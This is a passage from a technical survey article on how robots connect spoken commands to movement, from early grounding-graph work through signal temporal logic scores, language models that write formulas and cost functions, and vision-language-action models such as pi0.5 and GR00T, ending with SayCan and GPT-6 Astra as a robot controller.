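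A noun's meaning is a list of probabilities, one for each label used on the floor plan. The plan already labels each object as a bag, a chair or a cone, so the robot learns which label goes with the word "chair" but never has to recognise a chair. Prepositions are closer to what Harnad wanted, because their meanings are connected to the robot's own measurements of where it went.

To score a sentence, the program matches points on the path to the phrases in order and multiplies the scores of all the words. It uses this sentence score in learning, describing and driving. To learn, it takes the known paths and sentences and adjusts the word meanings to raise the score. To describe a new path, it takes a point every 5 cm, picks the phrase that best fits each point, and merges neighbouring points that have the same phrase. To obey a command, it gradually shifts the points of a planned path in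 whatever direction raises the score.

The robot learned from 250 driven paths, each described by a sentence of two or three phrases. The researchers then tested it in new floor plans with 100 commands of five or six phrases, and had it describe 100 new paths of similar length. The high marks for correctness were for sentences longer than any in training, which suggests that each word had a meaning the program could reuse. The judges also rated how fully the sentences and paths covered each other, and the average was 85.6%. They found slightly more than half of the descriptions about the right length, and more of the rest were too long than too short.

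The sentence score alone would produce poor paths because it includes angles but not distances. A point ten metres to the left of a chair scores the same as a point half a metre to the left, and a path loses nothing for going through a table. The researchers added a penalty for getting too close to objects, a weak attraction towards the objects in the command, and a final step that steers around obstacles. In Bayes's rule, the sentence score serves as *p*(*w* | τ, *s*), the probability of the words given the path, and these additions serve as *p*(τ | *s*), the probability of the path before the words are considered. The attraction may belong with the sentence score instead, because calling a point thirty metres away "left of the chair" is arguably a misuse of the words, which would make distance part of their meaning.

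### Following the structure of a sentence

Barrett and colleagues' sentences followed a small fixed grammar, but most people giving orders to a robot will not follow one. In *Generalized Grounding Graphs*, Kollar, Tellex and colleagues (2017) bring together several years of work on commands from untrained users, mostly for a robotic forklift.

Their program first parses the command, which means dividing it into nested phrases. "Put the pallet on the truck" has four parts that need a counterpart in the world: "the pallet" and "the truck" need objects, "on the truck" needs a place, and the whole command needs an action. An action or path is a series of positions and orientations with times attached. The program builds a graph that connects each phrase to its possible counterparts, and scores a complete set of choices as

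score = ∏ₘ *p*(φₘ | λₘ, γₘ)

where λₘ is a phrase, γₘ is whatever the program has provisionally matched with it, and φₘ is the statement that the match is correct. Suppose that the four probabilities are 0.9 for the pallet, 0.95 for the truck, 0.8 for the place and 0.7 for the action. The score is then about 0.48. If the forklift left the pallet on the ground beside the truck, the probability for "on the truck" might drop to 0.1, and the score would drop to 0.06.

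Because each probability concerns only one phrase and its immediate partners, the program can learn what "on" means from some commands and use it in others. The graph also depends on the structure of the sentence. "Go to the pallet on the truck" has nearly the same words as the other command, but here "on the truck" identifies the pallet instead of giving a destination.

The researchers wrote a set of geometric features by hand, such as whether one object supports another or how far a path moves towards a landmark. Pairing these features with the words in the training data gave 147,274 yes-or-no features. One of them is true if the phrase contains "on" and the first object rests on the second. Training then gave each feature a weight. The program therefore learned what "on" means, but from geometric features that people had chosen, as in Bailey's model. It also received each object's position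 and a label such as "pallet".

For the main test, 45 people watched 22 short videos of a simulated forklift and typed commands that would make an expert driver do what the video showed. They produced 285 commands, including misspelled ones and a few that made no sense. On commands for videos not used in training, the model correctly classified whether a phrase matched a proposed counterpart 86% of the time. Its accuracy was highest for noun phrases, at 91%, and lowest for places, at 70%.

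Carrying out whole commands was harder. Other people watched videos of the forklift's responses and judged whether it had followed the commands. They accepted 47% of the responses, compared with 28% when the program chose actions at random and 91% for the videos that had prompted the commands. For the 30 commands in which the model was most confident, they accepted 63% with parses corrected by hand and 54% with an automatic parser. The model's confidence thus partly indicated whether its response was likely to be wrong, and a robot could use it to decide when to ask a question.

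These results are now mainly of historical interest, but some of the errors come from the method itself. The planner searched a limited set of actions and locations, so the model only selected a sequence of steps and left the details of the motion to the forklift. It could not interpret "the second crate" because it scored objects one at a time, not as members of a group. In a related test with route directions, the program misinterpreted "don't go down the hallway" and had to turn back. If a score only measures how well a path matches the phrases in a sentence, a path down the hallway gets credit for matching "the hallway" even though the sentence rules out that path.

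### Scoring a path with logic

Logic has symbols for "not", "and", "always" and "eventually", so it can express a prohibition directly. Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, applies these symbols to signals, which are measured quantities that change over time. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists distance, speed, temperature and voltage among the quantities it is used for. The simplest formula compares a signal with a number, and larger formulas add logical symbols and time limits.

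Consider the command "keep away from the vase and reach the tray within 4 seconds", given to a robot arm carrying a cup. Let *v* be the distance from the cup to the vase and *r* the distance from the cup to the tray, both in metres. If we read "away" as at least 0.10 m and "reach" as within 0.05 m, the command becomes

G₍₀,₄₎(*v* ≥ 0.10) ∧ F₍₀,₄₎(*r* ≤ 0.05)

G means "at every moment in the interval", F means "at some moment in the interval", and ∧ means "and".

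A path either satisfies this formula or doesn't, but the logic also measures by how much. A condition of the form "at least" scores the signal minus the limit, and a condition of the form "at most" scores the limit minus the signal, as *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) sets out. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) gives the rules for combining these scores. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. The score of a path is therefore

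min( lowest value of *v* − 0.10, highest value of 0.05 − *r* )

with both values taken over the four seconds. Three paths show how this works:

| Closest to the vase | Closest to the tray within 4 s | Vase score | Tray score | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 m | 0.01 m | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.08 m | 0.01 m | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 0.13 m | 0.20 m | 0.03 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The score is positive if the path satisfies the command and negative if it doesn't. Any path that passes the vase at 0.08 m scores at most −0.02, however well it does at the tray. The third path keeps clear of the vase but is too slow. It might reach the tray a second later, but that would not change its score.

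According to *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016), a path must be disturbed by at least the size of its score before it starts or stops satisfying the formula. In this example, the arm could stray from the top path by any distance less than 3 cm at every moment and still obey the command. A planner that looks for the path with the highest score therefore also gets a safety margin. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) applies the same kind of score to movements that a robot has learned from demonstrations. In its example, a path that enters a forbidden region scores −0.05.

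Taking the minimum has drawbacks. Two paths that pass the vase at 0.13 m both score 0.03, even if one ends exactly at the tray and the other ends 0.01 m short, so the score doesn't favour the more accurate path. The scores also have units. If the command included "slowly", we could add a limit of 0.20 m/s on the cup's speed, but the minimum would then compare metres with metres per second. Someone would have to decide how many centimetres of clearance should count the same as moving one centimetre per second below the speed limit.

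### Where the 0.10 m comes from

The formula doesn't determine the figure of 0.10 m, and choosing that number is the hard part of grounding "away". The formula would be just as valid with 0.01 m, but the cup would almost brush the vase. The formula also relies on some other part of the robot to find the vase and measure the distance to it.

The designer often sets the score's threshold by hand. *Neuro-Symbolic Control with Large Language Models for Language-Guided Spatial Tasks* (2025) translates "right of" into the function max(0, (*x*_b + *m*) − *x*_r), where *x*_r is the horizontal position of the object to be moved, *x*_b is that of the reference object, and *m* is a margin. The function is zero once the first object is at least *m* to the right of the second. With a margin of 0.05 m, an object that is 0.02 m to the right gets a value of 0.03 m, the distance it still has to move. Most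 people would already call it "right of" the other object, so the margin reflects a decision about the task as much as the meaning of the words.

Another option is to ask the person who gave the command. Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh (2022), in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, describe a program that writes formulas with blanks where the numbers should go. In their example, a user tells a simulated robot in a grid world to turn on the lamp and pick up the cube. The program generates nine candidate formulas and asks whether the tasks have to happen in that order. The answer rules out six. The program looks in the sentence for the missing values, such as time limits, and asks the user for any it can't find.

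It then uses a demonstration to choose among the remaining three formulas. The right one must accept the whole demonstration and reject every shortened version of it, assuming that the user did no more than the task required. The user supplies the numbers, so the robot applies the user's standard and has none of its own. This still improves on a designer's guess, because people disagree about how much distance to keep from a vase.

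A language model could also supply the number, but its answer may depend on the form of the question. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the distance at which various models stopped calling two places "close". In yes-or-no questions about places in the UK, the limit for most models was far below the median distance between the places. When the models had to choose among three named places, the limit was 92–94% of the median for all of them. People's limits also shift with context, but here only the form of the question changed. These figures are for distances on a map and may not carry over to cups and vases, but the result is a reason to check any single number that a model gives.

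The number could instead come from behaviour. Barrett and colleagues' robot learned its best angles from driven paths, and a program could likewise record how much room people leave when told to keep away from a vase. It would probably find a gradual curve rather than a sharp limit at 0.10 m, and it would need different curves for a vase and a hot stove.

### Language models that write the formulas

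Writing these formulas takes training that most users don't have, so researchers now have language models translate commands into logic. Much of this work uses linear temporal logic, an older and simpler relative that uses statements such as "the robot is at street 5" instead of measured quantities. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested translators on three sets of English instructions and counted a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to the intended one. Claude Opus 5.5 was correct in 91%, 74% and 97% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 89%, 73% and 96%. Both scored lowest on the second set, which contained complicated nested conditions.

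Schön and colleagues' own translator is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. It produces formulas without writing text. When a fixed list of questions can cover the possible commands, it picks answers to questions such as whether there is a place the robot must never enter, and a fixed procedure assembles the formula from the answers. For more complicated sentences, it builds the formula one level at a time. It was correct in 80%, 66% and 95% of cases. Its formulas are always well formed, but they can still be wrong. If the instruction were to visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2, a translator that swapped the two places would produce a well-formed formula that sent the robot to the parking lot.

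Translation into signal temporal logic is harder because the numbers also have to be right. In standard units, "within half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots" become 1,800 seconds, 3,048 metres and about 103 metres per second. Ye and colleagues trained a small model to use a calculator for such conversions. On about 200 human-written requirements in English and Chinese, the model produced the reference formula 54% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4. The automatic comparison can reject a formula that means the same as the reference, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. Newer models have appeared since this test in May 2026. The requirements came from fields such as aviation and industry as well as robotics, and they usually stated their numbers, whereas a command such as "keep away from the vase" gives no number to convert.

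AutoTAMP, a system from 2024, uses a language model to translate the command into a formula in signal temporal logic, and a planner then finds a path that satisfies the formula. If the translation is wrong, the planner will follow the wrong formula. Li and Zhao (2025), in *T3 Planner*, reran AutoTAMP with GPT-4o as the language model on simulated robots moving around a flat map. It succeeded in 50–61% of tasks, and most of its failures came from translation errors.

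Li and Zhao's system uses the formula to check the language model's output. The model proposes a list of places to visit, then a time for each, then a program to steer the robot. After each stage, the system computes the logic score and prompts the model to try again if the score is negative. This succeeded in 84–92% of tasks with GPT-4o and in up to 98% with stronger models.

The comparison with AutoTAMP is not quite fair, because people had checked the formulas that Li and Zhao's system used, whereas AutoTAMP had to write its own. But it does show that a correct formula can greatly help a language model plan. When Li and Zhao removed the formulas from the prompts in the setting where the robot has to collect the right key before entering each room, the success rate of the first planning stage fell from 96% to 22%. This made little difference in the other two settings.

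### Language models that write rewards and costs

Instead of a logical formula, a planner can use a reward, which is a score to maximize, or a cost, which is a score to minimize. Language models helped to write such scores in two well-known systems from 2023. In *Language to Rewards*, a language model chooses and weights terms from a general set, and a planner finds movements that suit them. *VoxPoser* produces three-dimensional value maps, which score each point in the space around the robot. For the command about the vase and the tray, a map could give bad values to points near the vase and good values to points near the tray, and the planner would look for a path through the better points.

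Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objectives as Policies*, built a more recent system of this type for tasks that involve contact, such as pushing. The model GPT-5.6 Sol receives the instruction, a view of the scene, and the positions of the objects in a simulated copy of it. It divides the task into stages and writes a cost for each stage, choosing from a library of twelve terms. Each term measures an error *r*, such as the distance between an object and its target. While a stage is under way, the term adds a cost of

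√(1 + (*r*/*s*)²) − 1

times a weight. The scale *s* has the same units as *r*, so the ratio has none, and the planner can add up errors in distance and angle. This avoids comparing metres with metres per second, although the choice of scales and weights still determines how much one error counts against another.

In one stage, for example, the arm has to carry a blackboard eraser to a box. The model's score favours paths that bring the centre of the eraser towards a point 0.0465 m above the top of the box, keep the eraser level with the box, and keep the gripper closed around the eraser. The stage ends when the eraser is within 10 mm of that point and still in the gripper. The model worked out these numbers for this scene, so nobody had to specify in advance what "on the box" requires.

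The planner tries 1,000 variations of its current plan in a physics simulator, each covering the next 1.2 seconds. It averages them, giving far more weight to the ones that score best, carries out the first 0.08 seconds of the result, and starts again. Averaging is less likely to steer a cup into a vase when all the variations start from the same plan, because they will usually pass the vase on the same side.

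Lu and colleagues had the model write ten programs for each of four tasks. In simulation, 26 of the 40 programs worked the first time. The model then received measurements from each failed attempt and revised the program. The number that succeeded rose to 36 within two revisions and 39 within five. In one failure, the model had penalized letting go of the eraser in the final stage, when the arm was supposed to release it, so the arm held on. A second revision fixed this. The planner had followed the cost function correctly, so the fault was in the model's translation of words into that function.

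On a real arm, programs that had worked in simulation succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, with the objects in different positions. In three of the four tasks, most failures came from poor grasps. The researchers suspect that the simulator had the wrong friction for some objects, such as a 3D-printed cup that slipped out of a grip that had looked secure in simulation. The robot could fail in this way even if the words and the scores were right.

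A score can also help train a policy, so that the robot doesn't have to plan every movement from scratch. *CoDex* (2026) has a model turn an instruction into geometric constraints, such as the points where a hand should act on an object and the object's final position. A program finds varied movements that satisfy the constraints, and the policy learns from these movements by trial and error.

### Symbols that people can check

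One advantage of formulas and cost terms is that people can read and edit them. In the eraser example, a person can find the term in the program that keeps the gripper closed and delete it. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* gives further reasons for using formal symbols. They leave the robot less to learn, so it may need less data. They can also express a prohibition such as "avoid the red room" without listing the moves that would comply. Software can prove that a planned movement satisfies a formula, or produce a counterexample if it doesn't.

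Such a proof covers only the step from the formula to the movement, and it holds only as far as the model of the robot and its surroundings is accurate. It does not show that the formula matches what the speaker meant, or that the object labelled "vase" in the camera image is the vase.

Readable symbols come with a limited vocabulary. According to the survey, no known formal language can capture all of English, and even simple commands can fall outside a particular library. None of the twelve terms in Lu and colleagues' library directly expresses "stay at least 0.10 m from the vase in every direction". The nearest term sets a minimum gap along a single direction, so the model would have to choose in advance which side of the vase to pass. An engineer could easily add the missing term, but someone has to notice that it is missing. However, when Lu and colleagues removed the library and let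 the model invent its own terms, first-time success fell from 65% to 35%. The fixed library evidently helped the model more than it restricted it, at least on these four tasks.

The main alternative is to represent words by embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a network learns from data. Nobody has to decide beforehand which conditions a command may contain, and the network can in principle learn distinctions that no engineer anticipated. But this approach needs far more data, and people can't read or correct a limit of 0.10 m in an embedding. The survey treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, and many systems combine them. For example, in the systems that write costs, the language model that chooses the terms itself uses embeddings.

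Lu and colleagues also tried two policies that go directly from images and words to movements, on the same four tasks in simulation. One, π0.5, succeeded in all ten trials of placing the eraser on the box and in none of the other thirty. The other, OpenVLA-OFT, failed every time. Neither was trained on these scenes, while the planner had the exact positions of the objects and up to three attempts per program. The researchers kept the camera and robot arm from the policies' training, so unfamiliar equipment was not the reason they failed.

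## How do today's robots turn words into movement?

Lu and colleagues compared their planner with two policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without formulas or cost terms. Both are vision-language-action models (VLAs), whose networks learn first from images and text and then from robot demonstrations. VLAs are now the usual way to turn words into movement. Since autumn 2026, researchers have also been testing an alternative in which a general-purpose language model controls the robot without training on robot demonstrations for the task.

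### Movements written as numbers

The term VLA comes from RT-2, a model that Google announced in July 2023. RT-2 grew out of an earlier Google model, PaLM-E, according to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026). PaLM-E could take a picture of a scene and write a command such as "move the blue block to the left", which a smaller model then turned into movement. The RT-2 team removed the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to write the movements as well.

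A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a number. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one and repeats. RT-2 produced movements in the same way. Given a camera image and the question "What action should the robot take to move coke can to Taylor Swift?", it would answer with something like "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Here 128, 91 and 241 specify the gripper's position, the next three numbers its rotation, and 217 how far it opens. The robot moved a few inches and the model received a new image, a cycle that could repeat dozens of times in one task.

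Writing a position as a token means dividing a continuous range into steps. Suppose that each number runs from 0 to 255 and that a position number covers 10 cm, from 5 cm on one side of the gripper to 5 cm on the other. Each of the 256 bins is then 100/256 ≈ 0.39 mm wide. If the number *k* stands for the middle of its bin, then

position = −50 mm + (*k* + ½) × 0.39 mm

so 91 means 14.3 mm to one side and 241 means 44.3 mm to the other. Rounding shifts the target by at most 0.2 mm, which hardly matters for a drinks can.

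Bins also avoid the averaging that would steer a cup into a vase. The network can assign half the probability to a bin on the left of the vase, half to a bin on the right, and almost none to the bins in between. It also picks each number based on the ones it has already output, so the rest of the command can fit the chosen side. One disadvantage is that training treats all wrong bins alike. If the correct bin is 128, training penalizes probability on bin 129 as much as probability on bin 5.

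RT-2's main drawback was that it was slow. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the largest and most capable version had 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It ran on four chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second. A language model would also struggle to write finer movements in this form. The seven-joint arm that pushed a cup needed 350 joint positions for each second of movement, so the model would have to write 350 tokens, one after another.

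### Compressing a movement

Most of those 350 numbers add little information, because each position is close to the one before. FAST, a method published by Karl Pertsch and colleagues in 2025, removes much of this repetition. For each joint, it replaces the list of positions with a sum of cosine waves of increasing frequency, much as the JPEG format does with the pixels of a photograph. It then rounds the size of each wave, which sets most of the small ones to zero, and assigns a single token to each combination of rounded values that occurs often.

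The minimum-jerk model of reaching shows how much this can save. If a reach covers 10 cm and *u* is the fraction of its duration that has passed, then, in centimetres,

position ≈ 5 − 5.32 cos(π*u*) + 0.26 cos(3π*u*)

This approximation stays within about 0.6 mm of the true position throughout the reach. Three numbers therefore describe a one-second reach almost as well as the 50 positions a robot would need at a rate of 50 a second. A jerky movement needs more waves and so more tokens.

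### From an instruction to motor commands

The company Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model partly on these compressed tokens. The paper *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model handles a command such as "pick up the cup."

The model splits the command into tokens and turns each one into a vector, which here is a list of 2,048 numbers. It cuts each camera image into small squares, and a vision network turns every square into a vector too. The model also represents the robot's posture as tokens. All the vectors then pass through the 18 layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

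In each layer, the vectors exchange information through a process called attention. The network computes a query **q** for each token, and a key **k** and a value **v** for every token it may draw on. The token receives a weighted average of the values, in which token *j* has a weight proportional to

exp(**q** · **k**ⱼ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the query. The weight is large when the query and the key point in similar directions. The vector for "cup" can therefore draw mainly on the squares of the image that show the cup, and it can come to carry information about where the cup is. Nobody specifies which squares go with which word. The training program adjusts the network until its outputs match the training data.

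This main network has about 2 billion parameters and was initialized from PaliGemma, a model trained on images and text. A smaller transformer with 300 million parameters, called the action expert, produces the movement. It processes 50 vectors, one for each of the next 50 time steps, and these can use information from the main network's vectors for the words and images.

The output is an action chunk, a short sequence of movement commands that a policy produces all at once. In π0.5, a chunk lasts one second and contains 50 sets of targets. Each set has 18 or 19 numbers, which cover two arms with grippers, a torso that moves up and down, and a wheeled base. Simple controllers then drive the motors towards these targets. The system has no separate planner and does not check the path for collisions.

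### Flow matching

The action expert must output at least 900 numbers without averaging incompatible demonstrations. Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA that NVIDIA (2026) released for humanoid robots, do this by flow matching. In flow matching, the policy starts with a chunk of random numbers and shifts them in a few steps until they form a movement.

To train the network, a program takes a demonstrated chunk *a* and a chunk of random noise *a*₀ and mixes them. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, write the mixture as

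*a*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*a*₀ + *ta*

Here *t* is not time on a clock. It measures progress from pure noise at *t* = 0 to the demonstrated movement at *t* = 1. As *t* increases, the mixture travels in a straight line from one to the other with the velocity *a* − *a*₀. The network receives the mixture, the value of *t*, the scene *s* and the words *w*, and has to predict this velocity. Training minimises the average of

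‖*v*(*a*ₜ, *t*, *s*, *w*) − (*a* − *a*₀)‖²

over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of *t*. When the robot acts, there is no demonstration to mix in. The policy draws new noise, computes a velocity, moves the numbers a short way in that direction, and repeats. π0.5 takes ten such steps for each chunk.

This is a squared error again, like the one that steered the cup into the vase. But here the network averages velocities at each intermediate point, and the average changes along the way. Take the same two demonstrations, which passed the centre of the vase at 10 cm on the left and 10 cm on the right. Let *x* be the sideways position in units of 10 cm, so that the demonstrations lie at −1 and 1, and suppose that the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The velocity with the smallest average error is then

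*v* = [tanh(*xt*/(1 − *t*)²) − *x*] / (1 − *t*)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. In this formula it gives the average of the two demonstrated positions, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the mixture *x*. At the start, *x* is pure noise and provides no evidence for either side, so the average is 0, the centre of the vase. Later, a mixture on the right has almost certainly come from the demonstration on the right, and the average approaches 1. If the noise happens to start 3 cm to the right of the centre, ten steps move it as follows:

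| Progress *t* | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the right | 3.0 cm | 2.4 cm | 2.1 cm | 2.5 cm | 5.8 cm | 10.0 cm |

The position first drifts towards the vase, then turns away and ends where the right-hand demonstration was. If it had started 3 cm to the left, it would have ended 10 cm to the left. The random start therefore determines the side, and the policy passes on each side about equally often. If seven out of ten demonstrations had passed on the right, the policy would pass on the right about seven times out of ten.

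A policy that took only one step would land in the centre of the vase, because the initial velocity points there. GR00T N1.7 takes four steps by default. In this example, four steps would bring the start at 3 cm to 9.97 cm, which is close enough to 10 cm. But a start only 5 mm from the centre would end about 5 cm from it, at the edge of the vase, whereas ten steps would still bring it to 10 cm. About 4% of random starts are that close to the centre. Real demonstrations vary more than these two, so the 4% figure does not apply to a real robot, but the example shows the risk of taking fewer steps to save time.

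Black and colleagues combine flow matching with compressed tokens because each has an advantage. Training goes much faster with tokens, but a robot that had to write its movements token by token would react too slowly. They therefore trained π0.5 for 280,000 rounds with all movements written as tokens. They then added the action expert and trained both parts for another 80,000 rounds to minimise

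token error + 10 × flow error

### How often the robot can respond

Each run of the network produces a whole chunk, so the network can run less often than the motors need new targets. Chunks also help a policy stick to a choice. If it chose a side of the vase again for every target, it might start to the left and then switch to the right.

But the end of a chunk is based on an old image, so policies often carry out only the first part and then compute a new chunk. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later Physical Intelligence model that produces 50 steps and carries out 15 or 25 of them. Most of the robots take 50 steps a second, so they get a new chunk every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. In the earlier "okay, stop" example, a cup in the fastest part of its three-second, 0.30 m movement could travel about 9 cm in the half second before a new chunk took account of the word "stop".

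While π0.7 computes the next chunk, the arm continues with the old one. The model receives the upcoming steps of the old chunk as input, so that the new chunk can continue smoothly from them. Ai and colleagues trained it for this by simulating delays of up to 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds at 50 steps a second.

In Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, the model ran with one camera on a computer that fits inside a robot, and each run took about 126 milliseconds. The network that processes the words and images ran once and took 48 milliseconds. The part that produces the movement ran four times, once per step of flow matching, and took 68 in total. The developers reduced the full run to 40 milliseconds, or 25 runs a second, by storing the networks' numbers less precisely and computing only once what all four steps have in common. This caused no measurable loss in task success.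 A version of *GR00T N1.7* trained to flatten T-shirts produces chunks of 40 steps and learned from demonstrations recorded at 25 frames a second, so each chunk covers 1.6 seconds of movement.

### Short commands inside long ones

Cleaning a kitchen can take π0.5 10 to 15 minutes, and the words "clean the kitchen" leave out nearly everything the robot has to do. So the model first writes a sub-command for itself, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces a movement for that. If *w* is the original command, *w*′ the sub-command, *s* the scene and *a* the chunk, Black and colleagues write the policy as

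π(*a*, *w*′ | *s*, *w*) = π(*a* | *s*, *w*′) × π(*w*′ | *s*, *w*)

The same network handles both factors, but it writes sub-commands less often than it produces chunks.

The factor that produces the movement, π(*a* | *s*, *w*′), depends on the sub-command *w*′ but not on the original command *w*, so the sub-command has to include everything in the original that matters for the movement. If someone asks for the green cup and the model writes "pick up the cup", the colour is lost. π0.7 can avoid this because its input can include both the command and the sub-command, as in "Task: peel vegetables. Subtask: pick up the peeler."

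π0.5 learned to write sub-commands from two kinds of data. People labelled the stages of recorded tasks, and expert users steered a trained robot through household jobs by choosing one sub-command after another. When Black and colleagues had GPT-4 write the sub-commands instead, the robot did worse at putting dishes in a sink and items in a drawer. GPT-4 had far more general knowledge, but it had not learned which sub-commands this robot could carry out well.

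Ai and colleagues let people coach π0.7 similarly through tasks it has not learned, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The researchers can then train a separate network on records of this coaching, so that it gives the sub-commands without the person. Another network can turn a sub-command into pictures of what the cameras should show once the step has succeeded. Pictures help because a phrase such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should hold the handle. The robot gets new pictures with each new sub-command, or after four seconds if the sub-command hasn't changed.

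GR00T N1.7 also has two levels, which NVIDIA calls System 2 and System 1, but the upper level passes vectors to the lower one instead of sentences. The upper level is a vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters, and the lower level is a 32-layer network that turns the vectors into movements. According to Jetson AI Lab, GR00T discards the last 12 of the language model's 28 text layers, so it takes the vectors before the model would normally choose a word. Skipping these layers saves time, but vectors are much harder for a person to read and correct than a sub-command such as "pick up the plate".

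### Where a VLA connects words with movement

Inside a VLA, words affect movement through the vectors that the action part reads from the main network. Chen and colleagues tested this in π0.5 while it carried out a simulated task. Each time the model produced a chunk of actions, they replaced those vectors with ones computed from another task's instruction and opening image. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of the 200 runs without the replacement. A similar change to GR00T N1.7 redirected the arm in 121 of 200 runs.

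Neither policy completed the other task in these runs. The replaced vectors also carried information about the image, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the words. In a narrower test, Chen and colleagues kept the image the same and replaced the vectors for a single chunk with ones computed from a different instruction. The movement shifted more towards the path demonstrated for the new instruction than towards the paths for other tasks.

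Robots learn to connect words with movement from two kinds of data. From web data, such as images with captions, they learn what the word "cup" refers to by seeing what cups look like. From demonstrations, they learn which movements go with an instruction and a scene. RT-2 needed both kinds of data to move a can to a photo of Taylor Swift. She did not appear in its robot data, but RT-2 had learned from web data to connect her name with her face, and from demonstrations to move a can to a place on the counter. Google collected those demonstrations by having people steer 13 robots through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months.

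For π0.5, the most relevant data were about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes. These made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training, and the rest came from sources such as other robots and the web. Black and colleagues also trained a version without the web data to see what those data contributed. In one test, the robot was told to pick up one of five objects, and the named object was the farthest away. Without web data, it did much worse on kinds of objects missing from the robot data, such as a funnel or safety goggles. On ordinary household tasks, removing the web data made no significant difference. This is what we would expect if web data mainly teach the model what named objects look like, and demonstrations teach it how to move.

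How the network learns movements also seems to matter. An earlier model, π0, which learned movements by flow matching alone, picked the named object much less often than a version also trained with compressed tokens. In π0.7, the flow error adjusts only the action expert, while the main network learns by predicting tokens. The action expert therefore produces the smooth movements, but it uses vectors from the main network, which are shaped by training on words, images and action tokens.

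NVIDIA relies more on recordings of people, which can show how to handle objects without anyone steering a robot. It trained GR00T N1.7 on 20,854 hours of first-person video, with sensors that tracked the hands, and reports that going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion. NVIDIA has also previewed a successor, GR00T N2, which it calls a "world action model". Such models build on networks that predict video, so they learn how a scene will change as well as how the robot should move.

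Developers usually train a VLA further on demonstrations of their own task. In an NVIDIA example, a simulated humanoid moves an apple to a plate. A person records 400 demonstrations, all with the instruction "move the apple to the plate". The language model stays fixed while other parts of GR00T learn. This training can make the movement more reliable, but it can't teach the policy which words call for a different movement, because the instruction is always the same.

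This kind of training is becoming easier. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), customers can now upload demonstrations, train the company's latest models on them, and run the trained models over the internet. One customer, the robot maker Almond, spent four days training a model that lets its robot smooth the edges of spacers, parts used to build that same robot. Some customers had trouble with their network connections, which matters when every chunk has to come from a distant computer.

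### Choosing from a list of skills

Before VLAs existed, Google researchers built SayCan (April 2022), a system in which a language model broke a request into small steps for a robot to carry out. The language model could not produce movements. According to *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*, the robot had a fixed set of predefined skills, and neural networks estimated the value of each skill in the current situation.

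SayCan scored each skill by multiplying two numbers:

score = usefulness according to the language model × chance of success in the present scene

The usefulness is the probability that the language model gives to the skill's description as the next step. Suppose that someone says "I spilled my tea", and that the only rag is on the other side of the room. The scores might look like this:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Score |
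|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the rag | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Go to the rag | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The robot goes to the rag. Using the language model alone, the program would have chosen to pick up the rag while it was out of reach, and using the chance of success alone, it would have favoured the cup. After the robot arrives, the program scores the skills again. The chance of picking up the rag might now be 0.85, which, multiplied by a usefulness of 0.70, would raise that skill's score to about 0.60.

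In SayCan, people connected words to movement by giving each skill a description and training a network to carry it out. The language model learned from text that a rag is useful for a spill, and the other networks learned from robot data which skills would work in which scenes. The arrangement resembles Bailey's motor routines, except that the language model can interpret requests that don't mention any of the skills. However, the robot can't do anything for which it has no skill, even if the language model interprets the request well.

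### GPT-6 Astra as a controller

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on September 3, 2026. Williams reports that it can steer a robot by specifying exact positions for the gripper, which earlier general-purpose models did not do well. In one demonstration, an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and it produced a good likeness within five attempts. Astra was also briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot control, ahead of π0.5.

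*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports how Toloka, a company that sells data for training AI, compared several ways of using Astra on a two-armed robot. All the methods used the same low-level controller, which accepts positions or speeds for the gripper and returns camera images, depth measurements and the gripper's position. Each test had 20 fixed scenes. In the simpler test, the robot had to put the only object into the only container. In the harder one, it had to find a named object among three and put it in the correct one of two containers.

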